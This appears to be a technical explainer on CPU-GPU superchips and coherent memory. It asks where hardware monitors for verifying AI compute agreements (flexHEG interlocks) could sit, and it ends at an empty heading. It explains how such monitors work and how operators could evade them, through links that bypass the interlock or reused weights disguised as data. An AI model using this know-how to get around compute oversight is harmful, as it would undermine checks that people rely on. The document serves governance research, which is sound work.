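# CPU-accelerator superchips with coherent memory, and where a separate secure processor could still sit

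## The link between CPU and accelerator, and why a monitor would sit on it

An AI accelerator is a chip for the parallel arithmetic of AI and scientific computing, today usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). It needs a general-purpose processor, the CPU, to load its programs, supply its data and control what it runs. The connection between the two is called the host link. In a conventional server, this is PCI Express (PCIe), the industry standard that also connects graphics cards and solid-state drives in desktop computers. Since 2023, Nvidia and AMD have also sold hardware in which the CPU and accelerator sit on one board module, or in one package, and share memory over a much tighter connection.

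The host link matters for AI governance as well as for speed. Governments or companies that agree to limit AI development need a way to check what each other's accelerators compute, preferably without learning each other's trade secrets. One family of proposals puts a small, independent, auditable processor in the stream of data and commands that enters each accelerator. This works only if the data and commands enter in a single stream and a separate processor can be inserted into it.

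### The parts of a conventional server

A typical eight-GPU server built around Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has two CPUs. Each CPU has memory modules plugged into the board beside it, with perhaps one or two terabytes in total across both. Each H100 has 80 GB of its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor die, inside the same package. The CPU memory and the HBM are separate, so data in CPU memory has to be copied into HBM before the GPU can work on it at full speed.

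PCIe carries those copies. Each H100 has sixteen PCIe lanes, which usually run to a PCIe switch, a chip that forwards packets among several devices and the CPU. The network interface cards (NICs) that link the server to the rest of the data center connect to the same switches. A second set of connections, NVLink, joins the GPUs to one another and bypasses both the CPU and PCIe.

Most copying uses direct memory access (DMA). The CPU gives the device an address and a length, and the device reads or writes memory while the CPU does something else. DMA also works between two devices, so a NIC can write incoming data to a GPU's HBM without going through the CPU's memory.

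### What crosses PCIe when a job starts

Suppose a user starts a language model on one of these GPUs. The details differ by vendor and software version, but the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. The driver, which is the GPU vendor's control software on the CPU, reserves space in HBM and sets up a command queue that both the CPU and the GPU can reach.
2. The driver copies in the code. GPU programs are called kernels, and compiled kernels are small next to everything that follows.
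3. The weights (the model's trained parameters) come next. The CPU loads them from disk or from the network into its own memory, and the GPU pulls them across by DMA. At the 64 GB/s that this generation of PCIe can carry in one direction, filling 80 GB of HBM takes at least a second and a quarter.
4. Input data follows. For a chat prompt this is a list of numbers, a few kilobytes long.
5. The CPU submits work. It writes a command into the queue (which kernel to run, on how many threads, where in HBM the arguments lie) and then writes to a register on the GPU, a so-called doorbell. The GPU fetches the command by DMA and begins.
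6. The GPU writes its results, and a flag to mark completion, back into the CPU's memory.

The last three steps repeat for as long as the job runs. A model that fits in HBM therefore produces one burst of traffic and then a trickle, while one that does not fit can keep the link busy throughout. An example of the second case is FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners that proves which model wrote a given reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles a 400-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB GPU, with about 290 GB of host memory, by streaming the weights through in layer-sized segments.

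Much GPU activity never crosses PCIe. The GPU's reads and writes to its own HBM stay inside the package, and traffic between GPUs goes over NVLink. A running kernel can also launch other kernels without a new command from the CPU, although their code normally has to arrive over the host link first.

### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding security hardware, called flexHEG for short, to AI chips so that rival states, or a company and its regulator, can make checkable promises about how they use those chips. David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the paper's four authors, came up with the original concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

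The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor with an open-source design that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and does the checking. For verification, it can sign a certificate that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the exact number. For enforcement, the owner or a group of states can configure it to block work that breaks an agreed set of rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the guarantee processor as a physical barrier against tampering. For verification, inspectors only need to be able to tell later whether someone has opened it. For promises about future use, the enclosure must also erase its keys and, if necessary, ruin the chip when someone opens it, because an owner could otherwise break it open and keep using the chip.

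*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that could plug into a spare PCIe slot and read HBM by DMA, which Nvidia permits for third-party devices, or could only measure power draw. But a skilled attacker might fake memory reads that travel through several other components. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which hides a job's data from the machine's operator, also blocked such reads as of April 2025. For robust guarantees, Petrie and Aarne therefore want an interlock, a component on the main data path. An interlock is strong because it is "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator".

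This condition lets the accelerator be treated as an untrusted black box. If the accelerator is switched off long enough to clear its memory, and the interlock records everything that goes in after it is switched back on, it can compute only from what is on that record and whatever its maker built into it. The guarantee processor can rely on this without having Nvidia's circuit diagrams or trusting Nvidia's firmware. The approach should also need less rework for another company's chip, which is a large part of its appeal to Petrie and Aarne.

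Their scheme for counting the operations behind a trained model makes the dependence concrete. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, the usual measure of the size of a training run. Each interlock keeps a table L with one entry per accelerator, and sets its own entry to zero after a power cycle. Data that leaves for another accelerator carries the whole table as a prefix. The receiving interlock merges the two tables by keeping the higher figure for every source s:

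L(s) = max( L_own(s), L_received(s) )

The number of operations that could have contributed to a result is then the sum of L(s) over all sources. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single counter on A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, while the table gives the correct total of 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. The table needs only about 30 MB for a million accelerators.

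If even one cable into the accelerator bypasses the interlock, work done elsewhere can arrive without its prefix. The sum is then only a lower bound, with no indication of how far it falls below the true total. Data from outside the cluster raises a similar worry, since a developer could pass off the half-trained weights of an earlier run as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock either log a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of such data for an auditor to vouch for, or delay the data long enough to make the trick unattractive. Neither remedy works on data that bypasses the interlock.

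The interlock can't treat its accelerator entirely as a black box, because the scheme assumes it can find out how many operations the accelerator performs. It might use the accelerator's performance counters, which means trusting the accelerator. It might read the kernel code on its way in, which means trusting the chip to run the code it received. Power draw is harder to fake but gives only an approximation. More generally, the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample of each result and compare. Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU (the generation after the H100), enough to check one of the GPU's 192 compute units. They concede that such checks would be difficult if hidden state inside the accelerator influences results.

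*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, gives the interlock two jobs, supplying all the information that a compliance judgment needs and blocking use of the GPU when the check fails. Nvidia could build these checks into the GPU itself, but the report argues that outsiders can more easily audit and trust a separate chip with unambiguous access to the communication channels than a block inside a closed-source accelerator. This seems right to me for a state that cannot see into the American or Taiwanese supply chain. The drawback is that somebody could divert accelerators before the guarantee processor is attached, unless the maker pairs the two cryptographically so that the accelerator will not run without the processor.

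### Three tests for a position

Any place where a guarantee processor might sit raises the same three questions, and PCIe in a conventional server is a useful first case.

Everything relevant to a lone GPU in a PCIe slot passes over PCIe, because code, weights, inputs and commands have no other way in. This isn't true in an eight-GPU server, where the other seven GPUs can write into the eighth one's HBM over NVLink. For a monitor on PCIe to work there, a designer has to put interlocks on NVLink as well, or close one enclosure around all eight GPUs and their NVLink switches so that only PCIe leaves the box. The monitor also has to sit between the PCIe switch and the GPU to catch what a NIC writes directly into HBM, since those writes don't pass between the CPU and the switch.

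PCIe makes it relatively easy to physically insert a separate part between the CPU and the accelerator. It is an industry standard with connectors, and server makers already put switches and signal repeaters in the path. An outside company could build a part for it without the GPU's design files. The enclosure still has to cover the point where the part is inserted, or an attacker can wire around it.

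Can that part keep up with the traffic, and understand it? For the H100 generation, Petrie and Aarne give these figures:

| Path | Bandwidth per H100 | Relative to PCIe |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 1 |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 7 |
| HBM | about 3 TB/s | about 23 |

The PCIe figure includes both directions. An interlock on PCIe has by far the lightest load. As the interlock moves closer to the die, its load grows, and so does the share of computing power that encrypting the traffic would take.

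Understanding the traffic is harder than keeping pace with it. PCIe packets carry addresses and contents, but no label marking them as weights or code. A monitor has to work out from the addresses what each packet is for, and it would also have to read machine code generated by proprietary Nvidia software. Petrie and Aarne would rather have developers declare each operation as it happens and have the guarantee processor check the declarations. They estimate that these records would take 10 KB/s per accelerator, based on 10 kernels a second at 1 KB each. Ten a second looks low, since one pass through a large language model commonly launches hundreds. But even a thousand a second would produce only 1 MB/s, far less than the data itself. Pooling the records is the harder problem. They estimate that 100,000 accelerators would together produce 1 GB/s, so the checking has to be distributed.

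Even a well-placed monitor cannot answer some questions. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip searching software for security holes does the same computation whether its owner means to repair the holes or exploit them.

Whether a position that passes these tests is worth having depends on cost and cooperation. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an added cost of 1 to 2 percent is tolerable in typical circumstances, 5 percent where regulation requires it, and 20 percent with high-level political backing.

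### How far the proposal has got

Judging by the published record, work on a hardware monitor has not gone very far. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set a target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In the same month as the memo, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept that was being built from off-the-shelf components and was not intended to meet the full security requirements. It cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of which was the price of the AI processor. By April 2025, a prototype could take high-resolution power measurements. Such a device sits beside the accelerator and handles none of its data, so it tests the easiest version of the idea and leaves the interlock untested.

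Petrie and Aarne planned the remaining work as a $10 million to $100 million development effort, with separate projects for a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, a log of the accelerator's operations and automatic checks on that log. Their labor estimates total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding integration. They wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data center build-outs. It is unclear whether anyone met the 2025 prototype target, and no working interlock on the data path of a frontier accelerator appears to have been reported.

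Work on related problems has moved faster, partly because it doesn't require changes to the wiring. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that ties model weights to approved hardware, though its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips. FlashProve needs no monitoring hardware because it relies on a mathematical proof, but its overhead is about 72 times per GPU, according to Help Net Security. A proof that a particular model produced a particular reply also doesn't show what else the operator's accelerators did that day, which is what an interlock is meant to show.

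Coherent designs, in which hardware keeps the CPU's and the accelerator's views of memory consistent, break the "only path" condition at the host link. In Nvidia's Grace Hopper, Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin and in AMD's MI300A, the CPU can write a command or a block of weights into memory and the accelerator can read it in place, with no copy over PCIe. The wires between them run inside a board module or a chip package, which has no slot for another company's part. These products still have PCIe ports, but an interlock on those ports could work perfectly and still miss everything the CPU sends directly to the accelerator.

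## How NVLink-C2C joins Nvidia's CPUs and GPUs

NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) replaces PCIe between the CPU and the GPU in Nvidia's superchips. It is separate from the NVLink that connects GPUs to one another. It first linked a CPU to a GPU in Grace Hopper, or GH200, a board module with a 72-core Arm CPU called Grace and one Hopper GPU closely related to the H100. Nvidia's datasheet lists NVLink-C2C's total bandwidth across both directions as 900 GB/s, about seven times that of the H100's PCIe connection.

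Each processor can read and write the other's memory while an ordinary program runs, which matters more than the link's speed to anyone who wants to monitor the traffic.

### Short wires on one module

A PCIe lane sends its bits over a pair of wires with opposite voltages, and the receiver measures the difference. Noise that hits both wires cancels out, so PCIe tolerates slots, connectors and long traces. NVLink-C2C uses only one wire for each signal. Lockwood describes the scheme as single-ended and ground-referenced, meaning that the receiver compares the wire's voltage with the electrical ground that both chips share. The sender also transmits its clock on a separate wire, as Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* explains, so the receiver doesn't have to recover the timing from the data. This design works best over short, clean wiring.

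Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems*, break the bandwidth down. Each data signal runs at 40 Gb/s, each link has nine data signals, and Grace and Hopper have ten links each. In one direction that makes

40 Gb/s × 9 × 10 = 3,600 Gb/s = 450 GB/s.

This comes to 90 data wires each way, compared with 32 for a sixteen-lane PCIe connection. Each NVLink-C2C wire is also faster, because a PCIe lane of that generation uses two wires to carry 32 Gb/s.

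The link uses little power for its speed. In *NVIDIA Grace*, Nvidia's 2022 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Evans put its energy use at 1.3 picojoules per bit and claimed it was more than five times as efficient as PCIe. At the full 900 GB/s, that is a little over 9 watts, while a link one-fifth as efficient would use about 47 watts. Nvidia's *NVLink-C2C* product page now compares the link with PCIe Gen 6, a newer generation, and claims up to six times the energy efficiency and 3.5 times the bandwidth per unit of chip area.

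In their circuit paper *NVLink-C2C*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) classify the link as an off-package interconnect, meaning that its wires leave one chip package, cross the module's board and enter another. The wires are centimeters long. An earlier Nvidia test link with the same kind of signaling ran at 25 Gb/s per pin across 54 mm of circuit board plus 26 mm of wiring inside the packages. Faster signals lose more strength per centimeter, so a 40 Gb/s link on similar material would probably not reach further. A copper network cable can span a meter or more, but it needs circuits at each end that are more complex and use more power.

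### Keeping two sets of caches consistent

Processors keep recently used data in caches, small on-chip memories that are much faster than main memory. A cache holds data in fixed-size blocks called lines. If Grace changes a number in its cache and Hopper then reads the same address from main memory, Hopper may get the old value. In a PCIe server, software prevents this by copying data at agreed moments, whereas on a superchip the hardware prevents it for every line of shared memory.

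Arm's Coherent Hub Interface (CHI) sets the rules for keeping caches coherent. It defines the messages that processors exchange when they request a cache line, give one up or check whether another processor has a newer version. Grace's caches follow a common scheme called MESI, named after the four states a line can be in: modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. Before a core writes to a line that other cores hold, the hardware marks their copies invalid. A read of a modified line must return the new value from the cache of the core that changed it, because main memory is out of date. CHI also supports snoop filters, which record which caches may hold a copy of a line so that the hardware doesn't have to check every cache each time.

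*Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (Schieffer, Wahlgren et al., 2024) reports that each of these transfers is one cache line, which is 64 bytes on the CPU side and 128 bytes on the GPU side. At full bandwidth, the link could carry about 3.5 billion 128-byte lines per second in one direction.

The link also carries atomic operations, which read a memory location and change it in one indivisible step. Khalilov and colleagues used them in a ping-pong test between a CPU thread and a GPU thread that shared a one-byte flag. The CPU thread changed the flag to "ping" only if it was "pong", and the GPU thread did the reverse. They timed the full exchange to measure communication speed, and it was almost always faster when the flag was in the participating GPU's HBM than when it was in Grace's memory. A CPU and a GPU can therefore coordinate through a single byte without a driver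 call or an explicit data transfer.

### One GPU read, step by step

Programs work with virtual addresses. The operating system maintains a page table, which records where each block of virtual memory, called a page, is physically stored. In a conventional server, the CPU and the GPU each have their own page table. Grace Hopper adds a shared one, which is stored in the CPU's memory and can point to pages in either processor's memory.

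Suppose a program on Grace fills an array in the CPU's LPDDR5X, the large, relatively slow memory beside Grace, and a GPU kernel then needs one number from it. Following the account of Schieffer and colleagues, the read goes like this:

1. A GPU thread reads the virtual address, and the GPU finds no copy of the data in its caches.
2. The GPU looks for the address in its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent translations from virtual to physical addresses. If it finds the address there, it skips to step 5.
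3. On a miss, a translation unit in the GPU sends a request over NVLink-C2C to Grace's System Memory Management Unit, or SMMU. The mechanism is called the Address Translation Service (ATS).
4. The SMMU looks up the address in the shared page table and returns the physical location, which the GPU stores in its TLB.
5. The GPU requests the cache line that holds the number, again over NVLink-C2C.
6. The line comes back, the GPU caches it and the thread carries on.

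This involves no program on the CPU, and the operating system is needed only if the page has no physical memory assigned yet. In that case, the SMMU raises a page fault and the operating system assigns memory in the GPU's HBM, because the GPU accessed the address first.

Pages can also move later. Counters on the GPU track its accesses to ranges of CPU memory, and when a counter passes a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU interrupts the CPU. Nvidia's driver then determines whether to migrate the pages to HBM. The program doesn't have to initiate the move, and it keeps using the same addresses afterwards.

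A PCIe copy would instead move the whole array into HBM before the kernel starts. That traffic would have a clear start and end, but if the CPU later changed the original, the copy would be stale until software copied the array again. Over NVLink-C2C, only the cache lines that the kernel touches need to cross, in the order it touches them.

The translation service is an extension of PCIe that predates Grace Hopper. IBM's Power9 servers with Nvidia's Volta GPUs already used it over NVLink to read memory one cache line at a time. Grace Hopper still keeps a separate page table in HBM for memory that a program reserves for the GPU alone. The CPU cannot directly read or write that memory. PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, reserves GPU memory this way by default and then copies data in, much as it does on a PCIe server. On a superchip, however, those copies from CPU memory also run over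 NVLink-C2C.

Accounts differ on the last step of the read, caching. Schieffer and colleagues describe the line as entering the GPU's normal cache hierarchy, but Khalilov and colleagues found that only Hopper's small first-level caches sped up repeated reads of Grace's memory. They measured latency with a pointer chase, in which each read supplies the address of the next so that the reads cannot overlap, and repeated it on increasingly large buffers to see which caches helped. Hopper's 52 MB second-level cache made no difference for data in Grace's memory because it held only data from HBM, whether the GPU's own or another GPU's. Once a buffer of CPU data outgrows the first level, Hopper has to go back over the link each time it rereads the buffer. Reading another GPU's HBM was therefore faster than reading Grace's memory on the same module, provided the second-level cache held the data.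 The latency of crossing NVLink-C2C was the same whether Grace read HBM or Hopper read Grace's memory.

### From Grace Hopper to Vera Rubin

Later superchips keep the same basic design but attach two GPUs to each CPU. Grace Blackwell comes in two versions, GB200 and GB300, which differ in their GPUs. Vera Rubin replaces both the CPU and the GPUs. The figures below are nominal maximums, and the link bandwidth counts both directions.

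| | Grace Hopper | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs to GPUs | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| NVLink-C2C per superchip | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Even share per GPU | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| CPU memory (LPDDR5X) | 480 GB | 480 GB | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| HBM per GPU | 96 or 144 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |

Some buyers choose less than the maximum CPU memory. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, where Khalilov and colleagues ran their tests, has about 120 GB per superchip.

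The third row of the table assumes that the two GPUs in a GB200 divide the link evenly. If they do, each can receive at most 225 GB/s from the CPU, half of what Hopper can. Measurements from October 2026 on one GPU of a GB200 fit this. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports that an explicit copy from CPU memory to that GPU reached 211 GB/s. In another test, the GPU worked directly on arrays in CPU memory at 304 GB/s in both directions combined. The test reads two arrays and writes a third, so about 203 GB/s came in and 101 GB/s went out. In a third test, each pass over 1 GiB of CPU memory took 5.119 milliseconds, or about 210 GB/s.

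All three incoming rates are just under 225 GB/s. This is indirect evidence of an even split, and Graddon and colleagues don't identify the cause of the limit. But an even split would also explain why their GB200 read and wrote CPU memory about 12 percent more slowly than their older GH200, although the GB200 was faster at nearly everything else. Vera Rubin's doubled link would then only restore the bandwidth each GPU had with Hopper.

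### Measured speeds on GH200

Four teams have measured copies between Grace's memory and Hopper's HBM. The theoretical limit is 450 GB/s each way.

| Study | Method | CPU to GPU | GPU to CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalilov and colleagues | Copy program running on the GPU | 420 GB/s | 374 GB/s |
| Xu and colleagues | nvbandwidth, a bandwidth test | 419 GB/s | 371 GB/s |
| Schieffer and colleagues | CommScope, another bandwidth test | 375 GB/s | 297 GB/s |
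| Graddon and colleagues | Explicit copy of 1 GiB | 130 GB/s | 67 GB/s |

The second row comes from *Pie* (2024), by Xu, Mao and colleagues, who needed the figures to design software for running language models. They found that only transfers larger than 16 MB came within 5 percent of full speed.

The best results are about 93 percent of the theoretical limit, which is very good for any link. The slowest result is less than a third of the fastest on the same type of superchip, probably because of the software. Khalilov and colleagues used Nvidia's standard copy function to move data from Grace's memory to HBM and got 416 GB/s when the destination was memory reserved for the GPU. When they had reserved the same HBM through the operating system, the speed dropped to 8.7 GB/s because the function fell back on a slower routine that runs on the CPU.

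Bandwidth also depends on which processor accesses the other's memory. Hopper reached 93 percent of the theoretical bandwidth when reading Grace's memory and 84 percent when writing to it. Grace reached only 53 percent when reading Hopper's memory (HBM) and 64 percent when writing to it. When Khalilov and colleagues had both processors use the link at once, with background programs continuously reading large buffers from the other side, Grace's writes to HBM fell to 17 percent of the theoretical maximum.

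### One address space, unequal memories

A program on a GB200 can use one pointer for data in either CPU or GPU memory, but performance varies widely depending on where the data is and what happened to it before. Graddon and colleagues designed their tests to separate these cases. They used one GPU on a machine with two GB200 superchips, and they report medians of 25 runs after five warm-up rounds.

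Their baseline was a triad, a standard memory test that computes

a[i] = b[i] + s × c[i]

for every element i of three long arrays, where s is a constant. There is so little arithmetic in it that memory speed sets the pace. With 1 GiB of data in HBM, the GPU reached 3,963 GB/s. With the data in CPU memory mapped for the GPU, it reached the 304 GB/s already mentioned, about 8 percent as much.

A different test, which streams through 256 MiB of managed memory, gave a far lower speed of 14.1 GB/s when the GPU first accessed an array that the CPU had filled. Managed memory is a feature of Nvidia's CUDA software that moves pages to the processor using them. When the program had CUDA move the pages beforehand, the same kernel ran at 4,606 GB/s. A second pass over data that the GPU had already used ran at 4,504 GB/s.

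The 14.1 GB/s mostly measures software overhead rather than the speed of the link, because it includes the time CUDA needs to handle page faults, update page tables and migrate the pages. The GPU can instead access memory that a program reserves through the operating system in hardware, through the SMMU, without needing to migrate pages. A hint to CUDA had a similar effect. When Graddon and colleagues declared in advance that the GPU would access the managed array, the speed rose to 272 GB/s, close to the rate for mapped CPU memory. A hint that the array should preferably be stored on the GPU raised the speed only to 14.4 GB/s, because it didn't make the pages move before the kernel started.

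Whether to copy data or read it in place depends on how often the GPU will use it. Graddon and colleagues had the CPU update 1 GiB of data and the GPU then pass over it R times, and fitted the total time with a simple formula:

T = F + R × G

The total time for n GPU passes is F + nG, where F is the fixed time for the CPU's work and the handover, and G is the time for each GPU pass. For an explicit copy to HBM, F is 60.07 ms and G is 0.415 ms. For reading in place, F is 55.09 ms and G is 5.119 ms. With one pass, both methods take about 60 ms. With two passes, copying is faster, and with 32, copying takes 73 ms and reading in place takes 219 ms. The formula matched the measured times for both methods to within 0.1 percent.

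This gives ordinary AI software a strong reason to keep copying weights into HBM, since it uses the same weights for every word it generates. Khalilov and colleagues measured the difference on GH200 for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. They multiplied two 4 GB matrices of 16-bit numbers at 612 trillion operations per second with both matrices in HBM, but at only 36 trillion with both in Grace's memory.

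A language model's KV cache may not fit in HBM. The cache stores intermediate results for every token (roughly, a word fragment) of a conversation. Xu and colleagues note that for OPT-13B, a medium-sized model, it takes 800 KB per token, so one request of 2,048 tokens needs 1.6 GB. Their system, Pie, keeps part of the cache in Grace's memory and fetches it shortly before the GPU needs it.

A model works through its layers in a fixed order, which makes the timing predictable. If Pie moves the cache of m out of n layers to the CPU, the remaining layers can use the freed space, and the effective capacity grows by a factor of n / (n − m). Moving 10 of 40 layers gives a third more. The GPU never has to wait as long as

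m × t_swap ≤ n × t_compute,

where t_swap is the time to swap one layer's cache and t_compute the time to compute one layer. The fast link keeps t_swap low, and Pie reached up to 1.9 times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, use the link in a similar way for GPUs that several users share. A program slightly too big for its slice of HBM can put the excess in CPU memory instead of taking a slice twice the size.

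In such systems, the link carries some of the model's working data throughout the job, at a speed that depends on the software. When Graddon and colleagues ran a GB200 with managed data 25 percent larger than the GPU's memory and left data movement to CUDA, throughput fell from about 4,700 GB/s to 968 GB/s, even with prefetching.

The differences shrink when the CPU and GPU share one physical memory. Graddon and colleagues also tested GB10, the small Nvidia chip in the DGX Spark desktop computer, which has a single pool of LPDDR5X. The GPU accessed data it was touching for the first time at 154 GB/s, compared with 187 GB/s for memory that the program had reserved for the GPU. The CPU and GPU in AMD's MI300A, a data center chip, also share one pool of memory, in this case HBM.

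## AMD's MI300A and other ways of merging CPU and accelerator

AMD calls the MI300A an accelerated processing unit (APU), its term for a package that holds CPU and GPU dies with one shared physical memory. Laptops and game consoles have used APUs for years, but the MI300A is the first for data centers. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that ranked first in the world in 2025, has 44,544 MI300As, as Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*.

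AMD reached this design in stages. Its engineers had long worked on a concept they called the Exascale Heterogeneous Processor. According to *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024), the lessons from that work went first into the Frontier supercomputer. Much like a superchip, Frontier has separate CPUs and GPUs (the MI250X), each with its own memory, joined by a coherent link. The MI300A removes that link. In its white paper on CDNA 3, the chip's GPU architecture, AMD says that leaving memory modules and CPU-to-GPU links off the board saves power and space.

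### Inside the package

Apart from memory, the MI300A has 13 dies, or separate pieces of silicon.

| Part | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CPU die | 3 | 8 Zen 4 cores each, 24 in total |
| GPU die | 6 | 38 compute units each, 228 in total |
| I/O die | 4 | Infinity Cache, memory interfaces, external links |
| HBM3 stack | 8 | 16 GB each, 128 GB in total |

The CPU and GPU dies sit on top of the I/O dies. Three I/O dies carry two GPU dies each, and the fourth carries all three CPU dies. Each I/O die also connects to two of the memory stacks. AMD's specifications give the memory interface a width of 8,192 bits, with 5.2 billion transfers per second on each wire:

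8,192 × 5.2 Gb/s ≈ 42,600 Gb/s ≈ 5.3 TB/s.

That is almost twelve times what NVLink-C2C carries in one direction on Grace Hopper.

AMD's Infinity Fabric network joins all these parts. According to Chips and Cheese's *Inside the AMD Radeon Instinct MI300A’s Giant Memory Subsystem*, the CPU and GPU dies use it in the same way. Each die passes its requests to a block called a Coherent Master, which has a map of the memory. The Coherent Master sends a packet to the part of the chip responsible for the requested address, usually a second block in front of one of the memory channels.

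The 256 MB Infinity Cache sits between the fabric and the HBM and consists of 128 slices, one for each memory channel. Its peak bandwidth is 17.2 TB/s, about three times that of the HBM. Each slice holds data only from its own channel, and every request for that data goes through the slice, so no processor can bypass it and read an older value. The Infinity Cache therefore doesn't have to take part in the coherence messages between the other caches.

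AMD also sells a version without a CPU, the MI300X, which has two more GPU dies in place of the three CPU dies. Unlike the MI300A, which is its own host, the MI300X needs a separate one. HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal* explains that the same I/O dies can act as either an ordinary PCIe device or a PCIe root complex, the part of a computer that controls the devices attached to it.

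### How the CPU and GPU share a buffer

On a PCIe server, a simple GPU program needs one buffer in CPU memory, another in GPU memory and copies between them. On the MI300A, one buffer is enough:

1. The program reserves the buffer with hipMalloc, AMD's standard function for GPU memory. The driver assigns physical pages in HBM right away, and both processors can use them.
2. A CPU core writes a number to the buffer. The new value may stay in the core's cache for a while.
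3. The CPU puts a command in a queue in memory and notifies the GPU, which starts the kernel.
4. A GPU thread reads the same virtual address. The GPU looks it up in its own page table and finds the physical page that the CPU wrote to.
5. If the GPU has no copy in its caches, it sends a request over the Infinity Fabric. A probe filter, which tracks the lines that CPU caches may hold, shows whether a CPU cache could have a newer value than memory does.
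6. The number arrives from that cache, the Infinity Cache or HBM.

None of these steps copies the buffer, and no packet leaves the package, not even the command that starts the kernel.

On Grace Hopper, PyTorch normally still copies model weights into memory reserved for the GPU. Wahlgren and colleagues list hipMalloc memory on the MI300A as accessible to both processors, so the CPU can write weights exactly where the GPU will use them.

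The MI300A's address translation is less integrated than Hopper's. Hopper can request translations from the CPU's page table, but the MI300A's GPU can read only its own page table. Linux copies entries from one table to the other and keeps them consistent. By default, the GPU cannot use memory that a program allocates with the ordinary malloc function. Enabling a setting called XNACK lets the GPU wait for the missing page-table entry and then retry.

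AMD's documentation describes the shared memory as coherent in hardware. But *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a node with four APUs, probe filters keep the CPU caches consistent with the rest of the node, while the GPUs need software support to stay consistent with other GPUs and CPUs. The most likely explanation is that the hardware handles coherence within one package, and software has to help when a GPU caches data from another package.

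### What sharing costs

Wahlgren and colleagues tested a single APU in a four-APU node, using a pointer chase, in which each read depends on the one before. Reads from HBM took 333 to 350 nanoseconds on the GPU and about 240 on the CPU, so the CPU is faster at work that consists of dependent reads. GPU reads from the Infinity Cache took a little over 200 nanoseconds.

On the triad test, the MI300A's GPU reached 3.5 to 3.6 TB/s with hipMalloc memory, about two-thirds of the theoretical maximum. The CPU reached at most 208 GB/s, about 4 percent of that maximum. The GPU ran at the same speed whether the CPU or the GPU had touched the memory first. On GB200, by contrast, a GPU's first pass over managed memory that the CPU had filled ran at a tiny fraction of normal speed.

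How a program allocates memory still affects the GPU's bandwidth, which dropped to 1.8 or 1.9 TB/s with malloc. hipMalloc gives the GPU long runs of adjacent pages, each of which can be covered by a single entry in the GPU's translation buffer. The triad test caused 158,000 translation misses with hipMalloc and at least a million with the alternatives. A static variable declared as managed was slowest, at 103 GB/s.

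Memory from malloc is also slowed by page faults, which occur the first time a processor touches each page. A single fault took 9 microseconds to handle on the CPU. On the GPU, it took 18 microseconds for a new page and 16 for a page the CPU had already touched. Even with many faults overlapping, the GPU handled only 1.1 million new pages per second, or about 4.5 GB/s with 4 KiB pages. At that rate, it would need half a minute to touch all 128 GB for the first time. The rate rose to 9 million pages per second if the CPU had touched the pages beforehand.

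Coherence slows the CPU and GPU little until both update the same few cache lines. Wahlgren and colleagues had CPU and GPU threads use atomic operations to add to randomly chosen elements of one array. With about a million elements, collisions were rare, and both processors ran about as fast as they did alone, or often slightly faster when the elements were integers. With about a thousand elements and at least 3,328 GPU threads, the CPU fell to between 11 and 25 percent of its normal speed. The GPU never fell below 79 percent of its normal speed.

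Older programs run unchanged, so they still copy data between "CPU memory" and "GPU memory" even though both are the same HBM. By default, these copies reach only 58 GB/s, less than a good PCIe connection. When Wahlgren and colleagues turned off the chip's dedicated copy engines, copies reached 850 GB/s.

They also rewrote six scientific programs to use a single buffer. Memory use fell by up to 44 percent, and most of the programs ran at least as fast as before. In one, a neural network training benchmark, total time fell by 19 percent. Another spent much longer computing than the original because the GPU hit page faults on an ordinary C++ array. None of the six is a modern AI model, but avoiding a second copy would also help with those models, since memory often limits the size of model a chip can run.

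### What still leaves the package

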